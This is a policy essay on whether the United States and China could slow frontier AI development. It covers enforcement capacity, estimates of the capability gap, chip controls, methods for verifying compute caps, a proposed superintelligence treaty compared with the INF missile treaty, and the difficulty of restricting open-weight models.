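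Governments may lack the staff to enforce a binding constraint. The EU unit that gained powers to enforce the AI Act in August had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

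Fees from developers could pay for more inspectors, and a government could make each developer prove that its model is safe instead of having officials prove that it is dangerous. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad safety argument. Lifland expects constant disputes over decisions to block models, because the science of assessing their risks is immature. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against company profits.

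## How a constraint could hold across countries

A government can bind only the developers within its jurisdiction. If the United States slowed its own companies, Chinese companies could overtake them. Dangerous models would still arrive, a little later and from a different country, so the constraint would change who led the race but not end it. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that in September President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

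The objection has three premises:

1. Rivals are close enough to catch up while the constraint lasts.
2. They can keep advancing without the leader's chips or models.
3. They would keep racing even if the leader slowed down.

If rivals are years behind, the leader can slow down for a long time and stay ahead. If they depend on the leader's technology, slowing the leader slows them too. If they would slow down in return, the slowdown need not change who is ahead.

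### How far behind Chinese developers are

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead, usually estimated at 6 to 12 months, might have collapsed. K3 had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a leaderboard based on users' preferences, and it cost 40% less.

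K3 did much worse at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested it together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it fell well short of the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. That result is imprecise because CAISI based K3's hacking score on one benchmark with only 41 tasks, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

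The estimates from the autumn also disagree. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small gap in scores can still mean a large difference in ability. A model that scores 94 out of 100 is only about 3% below one that scores 97, but it fails twice as often. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to match one closed American model, though it still trailed the best ones by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

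Three to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between released American and Chinese models. The full gap may be larger because American companies have stronger unreleased models, though Chinese companies may have some too.

The size of the lead limits how long the leader can delay. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and its rival's speed does not depend on what the leader does. The rival will reach any given capability eight months after the leader would have at full speed, so the leader can delay reaching it by at most eight months and still get there first. At half speed, the leader would use up its lead in 16 months.

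An eight-month lead is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but it could cover the two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period. So the first premise is a good objection to a long national slowdown, but not to a short one.

### Whether rivals depend on American chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind".

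Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule issued that month is meant to stop this. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a report that companies would need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, so that Chinese customers could not use data centres there remotely.

The effectiveness of the chip controls is hard to judge, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them but might have caught up without them. DW (2026) describes Chinese companies responding to the controls by concentrating on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology.

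Chinese developers may also depend on American models through distillation, training one model on another's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write attack code, which leaves few examples to train on. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation.

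Even partial dependence would make the lead more valuable. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away for the leader and 20 for its rival. If the rival's speed doesn't change, the leader can delay by eight months. If the rival goes 20% slower because it has fewer new models to copy, it will need 25 months, and the leader can delay by 13. But this advantage will shrink if China succeeds in making its own chips.

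### Whether China would keep racing alone

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register any public AI service that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before releasing it. The United States has no such requirement. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and are reliable. A national standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, which mostly concern content, fairness and individual rights.

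Chinese guidance covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. China's compulsory checks apply to services offered to the public, so they do little about models that a company uses only internally.

Still, the Chinese government takes the danger seriously enough to list AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. It can also act quickly. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. So China could probably enforce a limit on its own developers if its leaders wanted one.

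Chinese officials did not welcome Amodei's September proposal. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of Cold War tactics and argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

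This reaction is weak evidence that China would refuse an equal limit, because Amodei had not offered one. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei used the same essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Chinese officials could reasonably read the essay as a plan to keep their country behind.

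Two months later, at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump publicly rejected global regulation that might constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risked little by saying this, and a country that is behind may favor rules that slow the country ahead. But neither government has made the other an offer that would test the third premise.

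### The September incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

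A hotline could prevent a disaster from getting worse. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the channel does not limit what either country may build, and a government can send a warning only if it knows about an incident and is willing to admit it. By mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

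The US-China dialogue may eventually do more to support a constraint. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries that test models the same way could at least agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### How inspectors could verify a limit

Suppose the two countries agreed to cap the computing power used to train any model. Neither would trust the other to comply, so they would need a way to check.

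Countries could start by declaring their large computing sites, including each site's location, number of chips and power supply. Inspectors could compare these declarations, which prove nothing by themselves, with what they find, and any large undeclared site would be a breach. Analysts can often identify a big data centre in satellite images from its cooling equipment and power lines, but they would probably miss a thousand chips inside an existing factory.

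The next step is to track the chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip when it is made and follow it to a declared site. A chip could also help prove where it is by answering signals from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

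Tracking can reveal that new chips have gone missing, but it can't find chips sold before the register began or chips from Chinese factories that stay out of the scheme. Existing controls are hard to enforce. In November, American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

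Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips at a declared site were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training and that the developer record the training process. Inspectors choose snapshots at random, repeat a short stretch of the recorded training, and check that it produces the next snapshot. If 1% of a site's chips were doing undeclared training, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

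This works only at sites the inspectors know about, and developers would worry about inspectors stealing their methods. A developer could also try to pass off reinforcement learning as serving customers, since a model produces huge amounts of text in both.

Finally, inspectors could compare a site's reports with its power use. If a site declares 20,000 chips, which should need 28 megawatts, but draws 60, it probably has undeclared chips. But inspectors can't tell from power use alone whether chips are training a model or serving customers. The table shows roughly what a 30-day training run would need with Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

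| Size of run (operations) | Chips | Power (megawatts) | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 | 110,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 14 | 11,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 960 | 1.4 | 1,100 |

Better algorithms move a developer down this table by reducing the computing it needs for the same result. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation run with only 10²⁴ operations in about two years and seven months. None of the four checks can detect the discoveries behind these gains, because a researcher can make them with small experiments and take them to another company from memory. Countries that cap computing by treaty would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, restrict research on algorithms, or accept that the cap will only delay developers.

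### A proposed treaty and a missile treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research as well as computing. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored site.

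An unregistered cluster could not quickly reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, because sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform that many. But frontier models use far more than 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would stop most frontier development and go much further than Amodei's pacing. The ban on some research would require inspectors to watch scientists as well as machines.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it even though they did not trust each other.

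| | Proposed AI treaty | Missile treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and no research that would get around the limit | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| **Declarations** | Chips and computing sites | Missiles, launchers and bases |
| **Inspections** | Continuous monitoring of how sites use chips | Short-notice visits, and inspectors stationed at one factory in each country |
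| **Easy to confuse** | Banned training and permitted use | A banned missile and a similar permitted one |
| **Outcome** | No country has adopted it | 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991; ended in 2019 |

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. American inspectors lived nearby and could X-ray missile canisters as they left the factory. This suggests that rivals will accept very intrusive inspections if both sides are inspected, and that inspectors with the right equipment can tell similar objects apart.

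The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Once the two sides had destroyed every missile of a certain kind, finding even one proved cheating, whereas AI inspectors would have to distinguish legal from illegal amounts of computing. A deleted AI model, unlike a destroyed missile, could also be restored from a copy. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, whereas AI inspections would have to last as long as the limit. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

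### Why open-weight models are hard to constrain later

All these checks concern the training of new models, so they don't restrict an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and published its parameters on 27 July, so a government that wanted to stop the model from spreading widely had 11 days to act.

Developers' safeguards do not solve this. In the joint British and American test, K3 helped with attacks despite its safeguards. NIST (2026) found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, might resist attempts to trick it better than similar models, but noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

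Running a model also takes far less computing than training one. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Someone could therefore run such a model on a cluster too small to require registration under the proposed treaty, and could train it further for a specific purpose.

The best open-weight model available when a treaty starts sets roughly the minimum capability that everyone will have from then on. If open models trail the frontier by eight months, a dangerous capability will be available to almost anyone about eight months after the first company develops it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found this gap narrowing for hacking in 2026. A limit on publishing parameters may therefore be more urgent than a limit on training. DeepSeek's new release policy suggests that some Chinese companies might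 accept a limit on publishing. However, such a limit would restrict open models, which let researchers and smaller companies study and adapt AI without anyone's permission.

### Waiting for others or acting first

A treaty could make each country's duties conditional on the other's compliance. For example, neither country could train AI systems above an agreed cap while both passed inspections. If one broke the rules and did not fix the breach within 30 days, the other could exceed the cap. This works well if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

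A constraint across countries depends heavily on how quickly inspectors can detect cheating. If they take three months to find a breach and the offender has another month to fix it, cheating could gain a country four months. If the United States started eight months ahead, it would still be four months ahead after China cheated, but cheating by the United States would leave China 12 months behind. China would therefore have more reason to demand fast detection.

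Conditions can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later some still have not. Most nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway, so a treaty can influence countries without binding them. But AI developers might gain more from secretly training a better model than countries would from secretly testing another bomb.

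The United States could bind its own companies without waiting for other countries or inspecting their companies, and it would learn whether the rules worked. But it could delay its companies only for as long as its lead lasted, and that lead is hard to measure. If American officials planned for a nine-month lead and the true lead was three months, they could lose it before they noticed. The theory of races also suggests that a leader becomes less willing to be careful as its lead shrinks.

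The best plan probably combines the two. The United States could require a wait of 60 to 90 days now and lengthen it only if China adopted a similar rule and let inspectors verify compliance. If China refused, American companies would probably still be ahead, though not by much if the lower estimates of the gap are right.

Chip controls both help and hinder this plan. They probably extend the lead that the United States could use to proceed more cautiously, but they also make China more suspicious and encourage it to build chips that no American register would track. The United States could offer to sell China more chips if the chips reported their location and China accepted inspections. That offer will appeal less to China as its own chips improve, and its small orders for the H200 suggest that it may already prefer to do without American chips.
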